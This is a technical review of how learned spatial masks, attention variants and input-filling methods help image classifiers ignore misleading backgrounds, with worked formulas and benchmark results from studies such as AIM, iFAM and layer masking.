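A simplified model shows when training pushes a mask's weight down. Suppose the predictor's output is s + w·m·b, where s is the object's contribution, b is the value of one background location, m is its mask weight and w is the predictor's own weight for it. If the target is y and the loss L is the average squared error, then

∂L/∂m = −2w · average of (y − s − w·m·b)·b

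If b varies randomly around zero with variance v and is unrelated to y and s, the slope reduces to 2w²·m·v. This is positive, so training lowers m and the mask closes. But training also lowers w, and when w reaches zero, the location no longer affects the prediction and training stops closing the mask. If b instead helps to predict what the object's contribution misses, the slope is negative and the mask opens until the network has made full use of b.

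The classification loss therefore trains a mask to hide only background that disturbs the predictor and that the predictor hasn't yet learned to ignore. Background that is spuriously correlated with the label doesn't meet this condition, because it helps the predictor on the training set. Nouwens also points out that a soft mask need not destroy any information. If it halves every pixel value, the next layer can double its weights.

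The Delft layer follows a design from reinforcement learning in which training did encourage the mask to block parts of the image. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) placed a three-layer mask network in front of agents that control simulated robots from camera images. The network added 0.2% to the parameters and learned from the loss of the critic, the part of an agent that predicts future reward. The agents trained against a plain background and were then tested with unfamiliar videos playing behind the robot.

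During training, Grooten and colleagues blended images half and half with random photographs. A background pixel then had a different value each time the agent trained on the same situation, while the correct prediction stayed the same. This made b in the formula above vary at random. Blending alone raised the average score over six tasks from 175 to 481, and adding the mask raised it further to 664. Without blending, the mask raised the score only from 175 to 183. On one task, the mask lowered the score slightly, from 526 to 504.

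Blending covers the object and the background alike, so it needs no outlines and should be easy to try with an image classifier. It would weaken a spurious background but not remove it, because the original picture remains half visible.

### Softmax attention

An older approach makes the locations compete for a fixed amount of weight. Jetley, Lord and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Pay Attention*, added this to convolutional networks. Let ℓᵢ be the feature vector at location i in some layer, and let g be the vector that the network computes from the whole image and would normally classify. Each location gets a compatibility score, calculated in one of two ways:

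cᵢ = u·(ℓᵢ + g), where u is a learned vector, or cᵢ = ℓᵢ·g

The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and a weighted average of the local features replaces g as the classifier's input:

aᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

g′ = Σᵢ aᵢ·ℓᵢ

Applying this to several layers lowered the error of a VGG network from 30.6% to 23.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *Reproduction Report on "Learn to Pay Attention"* (2018) confirmed the CIFAR-100 result with an independent implementation. But the modified VGG also had two extra convolutional layers and pooled later, so attention may not explain the whole improvement. Attention raised the error of a 164-layer ResNet by 1.5 points. Jetley and colleagues suggest that the connections that skip layers in a ResNet may already have a similar effect.

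They also claimed that the learned maps highlight the object and suppress background clutter. Their evidence was a set of example maps, an average gain of 6 points when networks trained on CIFAR images classified pictures from other collections, and a test of whether the maps cover the object. In that test, they thresholded the maps and compared them with the true outlines of airplanes, cars and horses. The overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 48%, 61% and 41% respectively for a VGG network with attention at three layers, compared with 32%, 28% and 26% for an earlier attention method. The maps did favour the object, although older methods that pick out conspicuous regions did better on airplanes and horses. But none of the classification tests varied the clutter while keeping the object the same, and the bird photographs were cropped to the bird, which left little background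 to suppress. In one of their own examples, the map from the lowest layer highlighted a rocky mountain rather than the climber. The score could also favour a large background, because g summarises the whole image and locations that resemble g can score highly.

Softmax also can't mask any location completely, because its weights are always positive. Since they add up to 1, it has to distribute the full weight even when no location is relevant. If a picture has 196 patches, 20 of them on the object, and every object patch scores 4 points higher than every background patch, the object gets 20·e⁴/(20·e⁴ + 176), or 86% of the weight. If the same 20 patches are in a picture of 784 patches, the object's share falls to 59%. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that some such dilution is inevitable if the scores stay within fixed bounds, because the weight of every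 item then shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows.

A sigmoid mask sets each weight separately, so all the weights can be low or all can be high, and more background doesn't reduce the weight on the object. But like softmax, a sigmoid never reaches zero. At a score of −4 the weight is 0.018, so 176 background patches with that score add up to 3.2, compared with 20 for an object that covers 20 patches with weights of 1. *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention* (2020) argues that many small weights like these can distract a model, and replaces softmax with functions that can give a region a weight of exactly zero.

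### Inhibited self-attention

Vision transformers use softmax in every layer to set how much each patch token takes from every other token. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) adds a "softmin", which applies softmax to the scores with their signs reversed and so gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The method multiplies the softmin by a learned strength α, subtracts it from the usual softmax, raises any result below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

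For four patches with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and softmin gives the same weights in reverse order. With α = 1, subtracting the softmin weights from the softmax weights gives 0.61, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.61. Clipping and rescaling these differences gives weights of 0.80, 0.20 and practically zero for the last two patches, which together had 12% of the weight under softmax.

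This shifted the models' attention toward the object. The share of the strongest attention values that fell on the object was more than 25 percentage points higher than in an ordinary vision transformer. Accuracy improved much less. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.6% to 83.8%, and from 81.5% to 83.5% for a second transformer, DeiT-S. These are averages of three runs, reported without a spread. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.9% to 79.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, rose from 39.4% to 40.4%.

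Inhibition has only a small effect on accuracy, possibly because it limits what each token receives from the others without removing any token. In the main model, the classifier uses an average over all the tokens, including those on the background. The background can therefore still influence the answer even when the attention map is sharp.

### Training a hard mask

A hard mask does close completely, but the step from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation can't train it. The glimpse model RAM faced the same obstacle and used reinforcement learning instead. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, found a way to keep backpropagation, and Verelst and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Dynamic Convolutions*, worked out a simple form of it for masks. For a location with score a, each training step goes as follows:

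1. Draw two random numbers g₁ and g₂ from the Gumbel distribution. Each equals −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Compute a soft value y = σ((a + g₁ − g₂)/τ), where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a setting called the temperature.
3. Set the mask to 1 if y is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, and run the rest of the network with that hard value.
4. In backpropagation, treat the mask as if it had been y, which has the slope y·(1 − y)/τ.

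Straight-through training uses the hard value in the forward pass and the slope of the soft value in the backward pass. The noise makes the location open with probability σ(a), so the network trains with it both open and closed.

For example, if a = 0.4, g₁ − g₂ = −1 and τ = 1, then y = σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35. The mask is 0, but the slope is 0.23, so the score still receives a signal about whether opening the location would have lowered the loss. At τ = 0.1, the slope here is only 0.025, but it can reach 2.5 when the noise nearly cancels the score. A low temperature therefore gives signals that are mostly tiny and occasionally very large. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which lowering the temperature reduces the estimate's bias but increases its variance.

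The method makes it possible to train a hard mask but doesn't train the mask to exclude any locations. Verelst and Tuytelaars wanted to save computation by skipping unimportant locations in each block of a ResNet. They state that without further constraints the best mask skips nothing, so they added a loss equal to the squared difference between the share of computation used and a chosen budget.

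This loss is so much easier to reduce than the classification loss that a block could open or close at every location early in training and stay that way. Verelst and Tuytelaars avoided this by first holding each block near the budget and then gradually relaxing the limits. Their masks still don't remove the background, because a skip connection carries the old features of a closed location to the next block.

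### AIM

The most thorough test of hard masks learned from class labels is in *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025). Its main experiments use ConvNeXt-tiny, a convolutional network whose four stages produce feature maps of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 locations for a 224×224 image.

AIM first runs this network on the unmasked image. It then works from the coarsest map back towards the finer ones, which is why Alshami and colleagues call the added part a top-down pathway. Each stage has two branches. One processes the stage's features with two convolutional layers. The other scores each location from the same features with a small convolutional network, and straight-through training turns the scores into a mask of zeros and ones. AIM multiplies the processed features by the mask, enlarges the result and adds it to the masked features of the next finer stage. The final classifier uses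 the sum.

A separate classifier at each stage also has to name the class from that stage's masked features alone, and its error counts towards the loss. Every mask therefore gets a direct training signal. On datasets with misleading backgrounds, AIM adds an active-area loss for each mask:

active-area loss = (r − t)²

where r is the share of the mask that is open and t is a target. The target starts at 100%, falls a little in each epoch (one pass through the training set), and stays at its final value, usually 25% or 35%, for the rest of training. The network can thus learn useful features before it has to give up locations. The total loss multiplies the active-area term by 6 to make it comparable to the classification losses. A mask that is 60% open when the target is 25% adds 6 × 0.35², or about 0.74.

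The version that stops at the 14×14 map has two masks, and the version that continues to the 28×28 map has three. A location reaches the final classifier if any of the masks is open there, so two masks that are each 25% open can together let through as much as half of the image. The two-mask version adds little computation, and it adds 1.9 million parameters to ConvNeXt-tiny's 28 million.

The table gives averages over repeated runs. Waterbirds accuracy is for the worst group, and "pointing" is the energy pointing game score, the share of the attribution map that falls on the bird.

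| Network | Waterbirds-100%: accuracy | pointing | Waterbirds-95%: accuracy | pointing | TravelingBirds: accuracy | pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 39.6% | 57.2% | 81.6% | 68.3% | 59.5% | 74.4% |
| AIM, 3 masks, 25% | 73.6% | 60.1% | 91.2% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| AIM, 3 masks, 35% | 77.1% | 57.2% | 90.7% | 63.0% | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| AIM, 2 masks, 25% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 92.7% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 85.0% |
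| AIM, 2 masks, 35% | 78.1% | 68.5% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 77.7% |

All four versions improve accuracy on all three tests, by much more than accuracy varies between runs. The largest gain is on Waterbirds-100%, where worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 78.1%. This is surprising because the training set has no bird on the wrong background, so nothing in the classification loss favours birds over scenes. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network forced to select a few locations will select the features that generalise best. The active-area loss does force the network to select locations, but it doesn't ensure that they show the bird, since a quarter of the frame could just as well be water.

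No single version gives the best results on all three datasets. A 35% target is slightly better on Waterbirds-100%, and a 25% target is clearly better on TravelingBirds. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose a target without knowing which works best.

#### The failed bottom-up version

Alshami and colleagues first tried a simpler design, with masks between the blocks of ConvNeXt-tiny itself, as in *Dynamic Convolutions* but without the skip connections that refill closed locations. It did badly on CUB, the original bird photographs. According to the supplement to *AIM*, accuracy was 72.8% with masks after three blocks and a 25% target, and varied widely between runs. Accuracy was 82.5% with masks after two blocks and 86.2% with one mask after the last block, which was about the same as without a mask. That single mask did focus on the bird. The top-down design reached about 88.6%.

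The masks stayed almost fully open after every block except the last, despite the active-area loss. This is probably because an early mask is based on simple features such as edges, and whatever it removes is lost to every later block, so keeping everything is safest. AIM's masks come after the backbone has processed the whole image, so closing a location doesn't deprive later stages of information. But the features at an open location may already contain information from the background.

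Each of AIM's masks depends only on the features of its own stage, so the coarse masks don't guide the finer ones. The term "top-down" can mislead because only the merging of features runs from coarse to fine.

#### Birds away from the centre

To test whether AIM's masks just keep the middle of the frame, Alshami and colleagues cropped CUB images so that the bird lay near an edge. On normally cropped images, plain ConvNeXt-tiny scored 87.9% and AIM scored about the same or slightly higher. On the off-center crops, the plain network scored 77.0% and AIM scored between 79.1% and 79.3%, depending on the version. AIM's advantage was larger when the bird was off-center, which is good evidence against a fixed central mask. Both networks lost around 10 points on these crops, at least partly because the crops often cut off parts of the bird.

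#### Accuracy without better pointing

The version with three masks and a 35% target gained 37.5 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100%, while its pointing score stayed at 57.2%. On Waterbirds-95% it gained 9.1 points while the score fell by 5.3, and on TravelingBirds it gained 12 points while the score fell by 1.8. The pointing score fell further in one of the supplement's tests of different targets on Waterbirds-95%, where AIM with two masks and a 30% target had a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% and a pointing score of 49%, compared with 79.6% and 63.5% for the plain network.

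A network can therefore become much more robust to misleading backgrounds without placing more of its attribution on the bird. This may be because the pointing score measures where evidence comes from, not which class it supports. Background features that support both classes equally do little harm but still lower the score. Another possible reason is that attribution maps are only estimates. A higher pointing score therefore can't replace a test with changed backgrounds, and a gain on such a test doesn't prove that the mask located the object.

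Some of AIM's gain may not come from masking. On Waterbirds-95%, the bottom-up version's masks were 100% open, so they had no effect, yet its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% with a 25% target and 87.4% without a target. The plain network scored 81.6%. AIM without an active-area loss reached 89.5% with masks that were 71% open, and AIM with a 25% target reached 92.2% with masks that were 18% open. Based on these figures, up to half of the improvement seems to have other causes, perhaps the training settings or the added layers. But the first few figures vary by 3 to 4 points between runs, so the split is uncertain. A control with AIM's full architecture and its masks fixed at 1 would show how much of the gain comes from masking.

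The same comparison qualifies the claim that the top-down design naturally produces sparse masks. A mask that is 71% open is sparser than a fully open one, but most of the background could still pass through it.

The separate loss at each stage seems to matter little for robustness. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-95% was 0.6 to 3.1 points higher in all six ConvNeXt versions that Alshami and colleagues compared, while accuracy on CUB mostly fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

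AIM's results also depend heavily on the backbone. With ResNet-50, one version of AIM raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% from 41.3% to 52.2%, while another lowered it to 40.1%. The 52.2% figure varied by 9 points between runs. With ResNet-101, AIM added about 2 points. On Waterbirds-95%, ResNet-50 with AIM reached at most 77.3%, far below the 91.4% that the same backbone reached with Group DRO, which, unlike AIM, needs background labels. On TravelingBirds, AIM helped both ResNets considerably, raising ResNet-50 from 50.2% to 65.2%.

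### Replacing the background with noise

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, mask the image itself and fill the closed regions with noise. Their selector is a U-Net, a network that first shrinks an image to capture its context and then restores the full resolution. The predictor, a ResNet-18, receives

masked image = M·x + (1 − M)·N

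where M is the mask, x is the image, and N is random noise with the image's own mean and standard deviation. Blacking out the background would produce pictures very unlike ordinary ones, and matched noise reduces that difference.

Training minimises the sum of five equally weighted losses. Two are classification losses, one for the masked image and one for the original. A consistency loss keeps the predictor's features for the two images similar, and a smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. The fifth, a sparsity loss, compares the distribution of mask values with a target distribution that has most values near 0 or 1. Penalising the average mask value would not work as well, because the selector could reduce that penalty by dimming the whole image evenly.

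The target distribution, a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, has a mean of 0.2/0.7, or 29%, but the average mask value on a sample of ImageNet pictures was about 50%. The classification losses probably pushed the mask values up, so the average was a compromise between those losses and the target distribution.

Formby and colleagues tested the network on ImageNet objects pasted onto random scenes, such as beaches and forests. Their network scored 60.0% with the mask, compared with 57.2% for a plain ResNet-18. It scored 57.3% on the unmasked images, so the gain came from masking rather than from a more robust classifier. On ordinary ImageNet images, the mask lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 68.0%. The accuracy gap between ordinary and pasted images shrank from 13.0 to 8.1 points, but almost half of that reduction came from the lower accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet-A, a set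 of unedited photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, the mask made practically no difference (2.1% compared with 2.0%).

The mask lowered accuracy more on the small images of CIFAR-100, from 75.5% to 67.0%. When Formby and colleagues removed the sparsity loss there, accuracy on masked images rose to 74.9%, and the masks became uniformly white. Without that loss, the training objective thus strongly favored open masks.

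A mask can also meet a sparsity target by removing areas that are already blank. In ultrasound images, masking the black area around the scan met much of the target, so the masks often kept the central part of the scan. AIM's active-area target raises a similar problem if object size varies, because the same percentage can be too small to cover a large object and large enough to include background around a small one.

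## Where to apply the mask, and how exact it must be

A classifier can still depend on the water behind a bird even when the mask follows the bird's outline closely. This can happen because soft mask weights shrink the background's values without removing them, or because a mask applied late in the network acts on features that already contain background information.

### Two leaks

The image with 196 patches illustrates the first leak. Suppose a soft mask gives a weight of 1 to each of the 20 object patches and 0.05 to each of the 176 background patches. The background then holds 176 × 0.05 = 8.8 of the total weight of 28.8, or about 31%. Whether this changes the prediction depends on what the background contains. If each background patch pushes 0.2 units towards a wrong class, the mask cuts the total push from 35.2 to 1.76, far less than the object's 20 units towards the correct class.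 But as Nouwens pointed out, later layers can compensate for a soft mask with larger weights, and training encourages this whenever the background helps to predict the training labels.

A hard mask closes this leak but not the second one. Suppose that earlier layers have mixed some background into the feature at an object location:

f = (1 − λ)·o + λ·b

where o comes from the object, b comes from the background, and λ is the background's share. A late mask with weight m turns this into

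m·f = m·(1 − λ)·o + m·λ·b

The weight m multiplies the object and background parts of a feature equally, so the background's share stays at λ for any m above zero. With λ = 0.3, a perfect late mask sets the features at all 176 background locations to zero, but the 20 features it keeps are each still 30% background. The mask could remove that remaining background only by setting the features at the object's locations to zero as well.

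Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far this mixing goes in trained classifiers. They ran each classifier on two versions of a picture, one with the original background and one with it removed or replaced. At a single layer of the first run, they replaced the features at the background's locations with those from the second run, then ran the remaining layers. If the background's influence has not spread beyond its own locations by that layer, this swap should change the score about as much as changing the picture itself.

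Replacing every background feature changed the answer in early layers but hardly changed it in later ones. On Waterbirds, the swap had lost at least 80% of its effect by 57% of the network's depth in a ViT-B/16 vision transformer and by 61% in ResNet-50. These are medians over the images that showed a lasting loss, about nine in ten of those where the background mattered. In the transformer, some of the background information may have moved to the class token, an extra token that belongs to no image patch and collects information for the classifier, rather than to the bird's tokens. A mask on the patch tokens would miss it in either case.

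### Early and late masks on the same birds

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared the two placements. They trained classifiers to recognise the 200 species in CUB and tested them on Waterbirds images. The task was still to identify the species, so the figures below are ordinary accuracies, not worst-group accuracies. They produced the masks with a segmentation network trained on CUB's human-drawn outlines. For early masking, they multiplied the image by the mask. For late masking, they shrank the mask and multiplied the network's final feature map by it. "Frozen" means that only the final classifier was trained, and "fine-tuned" means that the whole network was.

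| Network | Mask | Waterbirds, frozen | Waterbirds, fine-tuned | CUB, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | None | 66.0% | 76.2% | 89.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Late | 78.0% | 78.4% | 88.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Early | 80.1% | 87.0% | 90.3% |
| ViT-Base | None | 76.6% | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| ViT-Base | Late | 76.6% | 74.8% | 90.7% |
| ViT-Base | Early | 86.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |

Early masking gave the best result on changed backgrounds in every setting. Late masking did nearly as well only in the frozen convolutional network, where it gained 12 points and early masking gained 14. Convolutional features depend mostly on the pixels near them, so a late mask can still separate the bird from much of its surroundings. Late masking gained nothing in the frozen transformer, where every token can use information from every other token from the first layer.

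Fine-tuning widened the difference for ConvNeXt, raising accuracy by 6.9 points with the early mask but only 0.5 with the late one. This is probably because fine-tuning also changes the layers before the late mask. Habitat helps identify species in the CUB photographs, so the classification loss rewards putting habitat information into the bird features, which the mask keeps.

Moving ConvNeXt's mask one stage earlier raised accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.0 points in the small version, 1.6 in the base version and 0.3 in the large one. Applying the mask to the image itself added another 6.7 to 8.5 points. Most of the harmful mixing therefore happened before the last stage.

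The transformer's late-masking result depends heavily on the final classifier's input. In the table, that input is both the class token and the average of the patch tokens, and late masking scores 14 points lower than early masking. When Aniraj and colleagues used the patch tokens alone, the difference shrank to less than 5 points: the fine-tuned network scored 84.5% with a late mask and 89.2% with an early one. Leakage through the class token can't fully explain the larger difference, because a late-masked network that used only the class token scored 80.5%, better than the 74.8% for both together.

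### iFAM

The masks in that comparison required human outlines for training. The same group's later model, iFAM, learns an early, hard mask from class labels instead. It consists of two vision transformers that run one after the other (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025, *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*). Except on medical images, both transformers start from DINOv2, a model pretrained on photographs without labels. The ViT-Base above also started from DINOv2.

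1. The first transformer processes the whole image. A part-discovery method, PDiscoFormer, divides the patch tokens among K foreground parts and the background. Each part has a prototype, a learned vector that represents it, and all classes share the same parts. A token starts with a soft weight for every region, and Gumbel-softmax pushes one of these weights close to 1.
2. iFAM rounds the weights so that each token belongs to exactly one region. It then merges the K parts into a single mask of zeros and ones.
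3. The second transformer classifies the image from the open tokens only. In every layer, it adds a number Mᵢⱼ to the attention score between tokens i and j. Mᵢⱼ is 0 if both tokens are open and −∞ if either is closed.

Since exp(−∞) is 0, softmax gives a closed token a weight of exactly zero. If four patches have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for example, closing the last two leaves weights of 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. This happens in every layer, so no later layer can mix the background back in. (A closed token's own row of scores contains only −∞, which makes its softmax 0/0, so an implementation has to skip these rows or drop the tokens.)

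The two transformers train together, each with its own classification loss, and straight-through training lets the second one's loss adjust the first one's mask. Further losses keep the parts' prototypes distinct and favour background near the edges of the image. The background loss suits photographs of birds, but Aniraj and colleagues switched it off for chest X-rays, where the finding can lie near the edge.

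The −∞ mask guarantees that the contents of closed patches don't reach the predictor. But an open patch on the bird's outline still includes some background pixels. The selector also processes the whole image, so its choice of patches can carry information about the background. It could, for example, open one extra patch whenever the scene contains water. The part-shaping losses make this kind of encoding less likely but don't rule it out.

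#### How much the mask adds

On the two-class Waterbirds test, iFAM's worst-group accuracy was 97.0%. With the true bird outlines as masks, worst-group accuracy appears to have been 97.2% when the mask was applied early and 84.0% when it was applied late. Background leaking into the late-masked network's features can't explain all of this apparent 13-point gap, because DINOv2 fine-tuned without any mask is exposed to at least as much background and still reached about 95.8%. Some of the gap probably comes from how the late-masked network was trained or how it pooled its features.

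The unmasked result also limits how much credit the mask deserves here. DINOv2 fine-tuned without a mask beat every earlier debiasing method in the comparison, including Group DRO at 90.6%, but the same transformer pretrained on ImageNet did not. The earlier methods used ResNet-50, so the comparison mostly reflects the pretrained network, and iFAM's mask added only about 1.2 points over fine-tuned DINOv2. Anyone who builds a mask on top of DINOv2 should first compare it with fine-tuned DINOv2 alone.

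Masking made a much bigger difference on CUB, which has 200 species. When trained on CUB and tested on changed backgrounds, iFAM scored 86.2%, compared with 76.6% for frozen DINOv2 and 68.4% for fine-tuned DINOv2. PDiscoFormer, which applies soft part masks to late features, scored at most 76.8%. Aniraj and colleagues conclude that late masking cannot get much beyond 76%, even with masks from a supervised segmentation network. This contradicts their own 2023 experiments, in which the late mask on patch tokens alone reached 84.5%, so the evidence for such a limit is weak. iFAM's result is still impressive because, unlike that late mask, its mask did not rely on human outlines.

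On ImageNet-9, iFAM's background gap was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for DINOv2 with the same size of transformer and 5.3 for a larger one. iFAM's gap was smaller than that of the same-size DINOv2 because its accuracy on random backgrounds was higher (91.1% compared with 87.1%), while accuracy on same-class backgrounds was almost the same (93.5% and 93.1%). On the original photographs, iFAM's accuracy was lower, at 97.5% compared with 98.1%.

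On MetaShift's cats and dogs, iFAM reached 88.6% in the worst group. The best competing late mask, AIM, reached about 83%. This AIM is an attentive-probing method, which trains a soft attention layer on top of a pretrained network, and is unrelated to the AIM of Alshami and colleagues.

An ablation study, which removes one component at a time, helps to compare the two leaks:

| Version of iFAM, K = 4 | 200 species, changed backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
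|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Soft masks | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| No second transformer (late masking) | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| One part, no part-shaping losses | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No classification loss in the first stage | 85.0% | 82.3% |
| Second transformer frozen | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Late masking lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points, and soft masks lowered it by 0.4 to 2.3. But Gumbel-softmax had pushed the soft weights close to 0 or 1, so a mask with many intermediate weights might let through more information from the masked regions. The part-shaping losses mattered nearly as much as the second transformer. Without them, the selector learns mainly from the classification losses, which don't distinguish a useful object from a useful background.

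The second transformer also adds computation. Aniraj and colleagues estimate 22.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.5 billion for a single transformer, if the object covers 30% of the patches and the program drops the rest. The program can't drop patches during training because the straight-through method needs the closed tokens too.

#### Removing parts and tokens after training

Because the parts keep their meaning from image to image, a user can inspect them and switch one off without retraining. On MetaShift, iFAM with eight parts had a worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, and one of the parts covered indoor furnishings instead of animals. Removing that part raised worst-group accuracy to 81.7%. But the version with four parts scored 88.6% without any removal, so the number of parts mattered more than removing the faulty one. A program can automate the removal by leaving out each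 part in turn and measuring accuracy on validation images. Those images must break the link between class and background, because otherwise the furnishings part would still seem to improve accuracy.

A second intervention removes single tokens. For each part, iFAM sets a distance threshold so that 99% of the training tokens lie within it of the part's prototype. At test time, it reassigns any token beyond the threshold to the background. This added 0.5 to 0.7 points on the 200 species. Combined with removing one part, it brought worst-group accuracy on MetaShift to 83.0%.

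Both interventions also helped on a set of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung, where drainage tubes are a false cue. The AUC in the worst group rose from 0.659 to 0.690, compared with 0.481 for PDiscoFormer and 0.720 with true bounding boxes. Even with true boxes, the worst-group AUC was far below the overall AUC of about 0.92. One likely reason is that a tube can lie inside the region the classifier needs, in which case a spatial mask can't remove the tube without also removing part of that region.

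### What to put in place of removed pixels

A vision transformer can drop a patch, but a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so whatever fills the masked area is itself an input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out random 16×16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and found that ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with the picture. This distortion is called missingness bias. A small vision transformer that dropped the same patches mostly kept its original predictions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of this contrast.

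The advantage comes from dropping the tokens, and a transformer that receives black patches can be biased too. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested one that looked for tumours in brain scans. Black patches shifted its answers towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without patches removed:

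bias = Σ qₖ·log(qₖ/pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of complete images assigned to class k, and qₖ is the share after removal. If a model answers "tumour" for 50% of complete scans and 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2·log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. Zero would mean no shift.

Their remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its class scores z to W·z + b, where W is a small matrix and b a vector. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers. This correction often worked as well as retraining the model on masked inputs. Its drawback for a robust classifier is that it is trained to reproduce the model's output on the complete image, even if that output relied on the background.

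Training the predictor on masked images avoids that problem. In the 2023 bird experiments, a frozen ConvNeXt-Base with a classifier trained on ordinary CUB photographs scored 88.0% on ordinary photographs and 77.5% on masked ones. Training the classifier on masked photographs raised the score on masked photographs to 85.7%. Without such training, the transformer's score fell less, from 89.2% on ordinary photographs to 87.7% on masked ones.

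Retraining probably also explains why the best depth for an intervention differs between studies. Wang and Lu kept the classifier fixed and trained a small module to replace the background's features with estimates of what they would be without that background. For a transformer on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.5% when the module acted at 10% of the network's depth, 91.8% at 50% and 83.6% at 92%. Removing the background from the image gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.8% and lowered accuracy on images with matching backgrounds from 98.2% to 93.3%. A classifier that has never trained without backgrounds does better if its first layers still receive a normal image. Choosing the depth separately for each image raised worst-group accuracy to 94.5%, but this method needs a background mask at test time and pairs of images with and without the background for training.

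#### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a way to run an existing convolutional network on an irregular region without retraining. Their method, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the features. At each convolutional layer it does the following:

1. It sets the closed locations to zero.
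2. It fills the closed locations next to the mask's edge with the average of their open neighbours, then fills the next ring from that one, until the filled strip is as wide as the kernel.
3. It applies the convolution.
4. It updates the mask so that an output location is open if any location under the kernel was open.

The second step prevents false edges. If an open pixel with value 0.6 is next to a black one, the kernel with weights 1 and −1 outputs 0.6 at the border. After filling, both pixels are 0.6 and the output is 0. The final pooling step averages over open locations only. If 5 of 49 locations are open, an ordinary average over all 49 would shrink the object's features to about a tenth of their normal size.

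With layer masking, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when half of each image was removed in random 16×16 squares. Its average accuracy across all amounts of removal was about 58% with layer masking, 24% with grey squares and 18% with black ones. Nearly all of the advantage over grey depended on the filling step. In a broader set of tests, average accuracy was 56% with that step, 45% without it and 44% with plain grey.

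The outline of a black or grey hole can also reveal what was there, as when a hole shaped like sunglasses suggests sunglasses. To measure this, Balasubramanian and Feizi first removed the object and recorded how often the network still named it. They then cut the mask into four quarters, moved each to the opposite corner and tested again, which removed the same amount of the image but without the object's outline. Layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the object removed and the highest with the scrambled mask, so its outlines revealed the least. A ResNet-50 trained with grey patches coped well with missing areas but still used the outlines of some objects, so training on masked images is only a partial remedy.

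When a mask hides only the background, the mask's outline is usually legitimate evidence because it matches the object's shape. The outline becomes misleading when the selector draws it wrongly, as in Shen and Amit's experiment, where a mask could remove part of a 9 so that it looked like a 7.

### When the mask is wrong

How exact a mask must be depends on what it wrongly keeps or removes. In the 196-patch image, suppose a bad mask keeps 15 of the 20 object patches and 30 background patches. Its overlap with the true outline (intersection over union) is 15/50, or 30%. If each object patch adds 1 unit to the right class and each background patch adds 0.2 units to a wrong one, the right class still leads by 15 − 6 = 9 units. But if those 30 patches show another animal and each adds 1 unit to that animal's class, the classifier picks the wrong animal by 30 units to 15.

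iFAM's masks were also far from exact. On the 200 species with changed backgrounds, the overlap between its masks and the true outlines was 63.7% with four parts and 70.2% with sixteen, yet accuracy was 86.1% and 86.2%. The 2023 model with masks from a supervised segmentation network scored 88.8%, so better outlines would gain a few points at most.

Wallenberg and Forssén (2017), in *Attentional Masking for Pre-trained Deep Networks*, varied the errors systematically. They took photographs that often contained several objects, with a human-drawn mask for the target, and gradually shrank or enlarged that mask. The network was VGG-F, an early convolutional design, and they applied masks only at test time. Their own method masks the features at every level, in proportion to how much of each receptive field lies on the target, and then blends the result with the unmasked features:

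R = μ·(masked features) + (1 − μ)·(unmasked features)

With μ = 0.8, a fully masked location keeps 20% of its value. The masking is deliberately incomplete, so some of the object remains when the mask wrongly covers it.

In images with several objects, the multi-level method cut the error rate to 54% of the unmasked network's, compared with 65% for masking the input and 91% for masking only late features, with each method at its best mask size. The multi-level method also lost less accuracy when the mask was too small. In a second test, with only 40 images, a robot's cameras photographed toys on a plain surface, and a program drew imperfect masks. The multi-level method made 4% as many errors as the unmasked network, and input masking made 17% as many.

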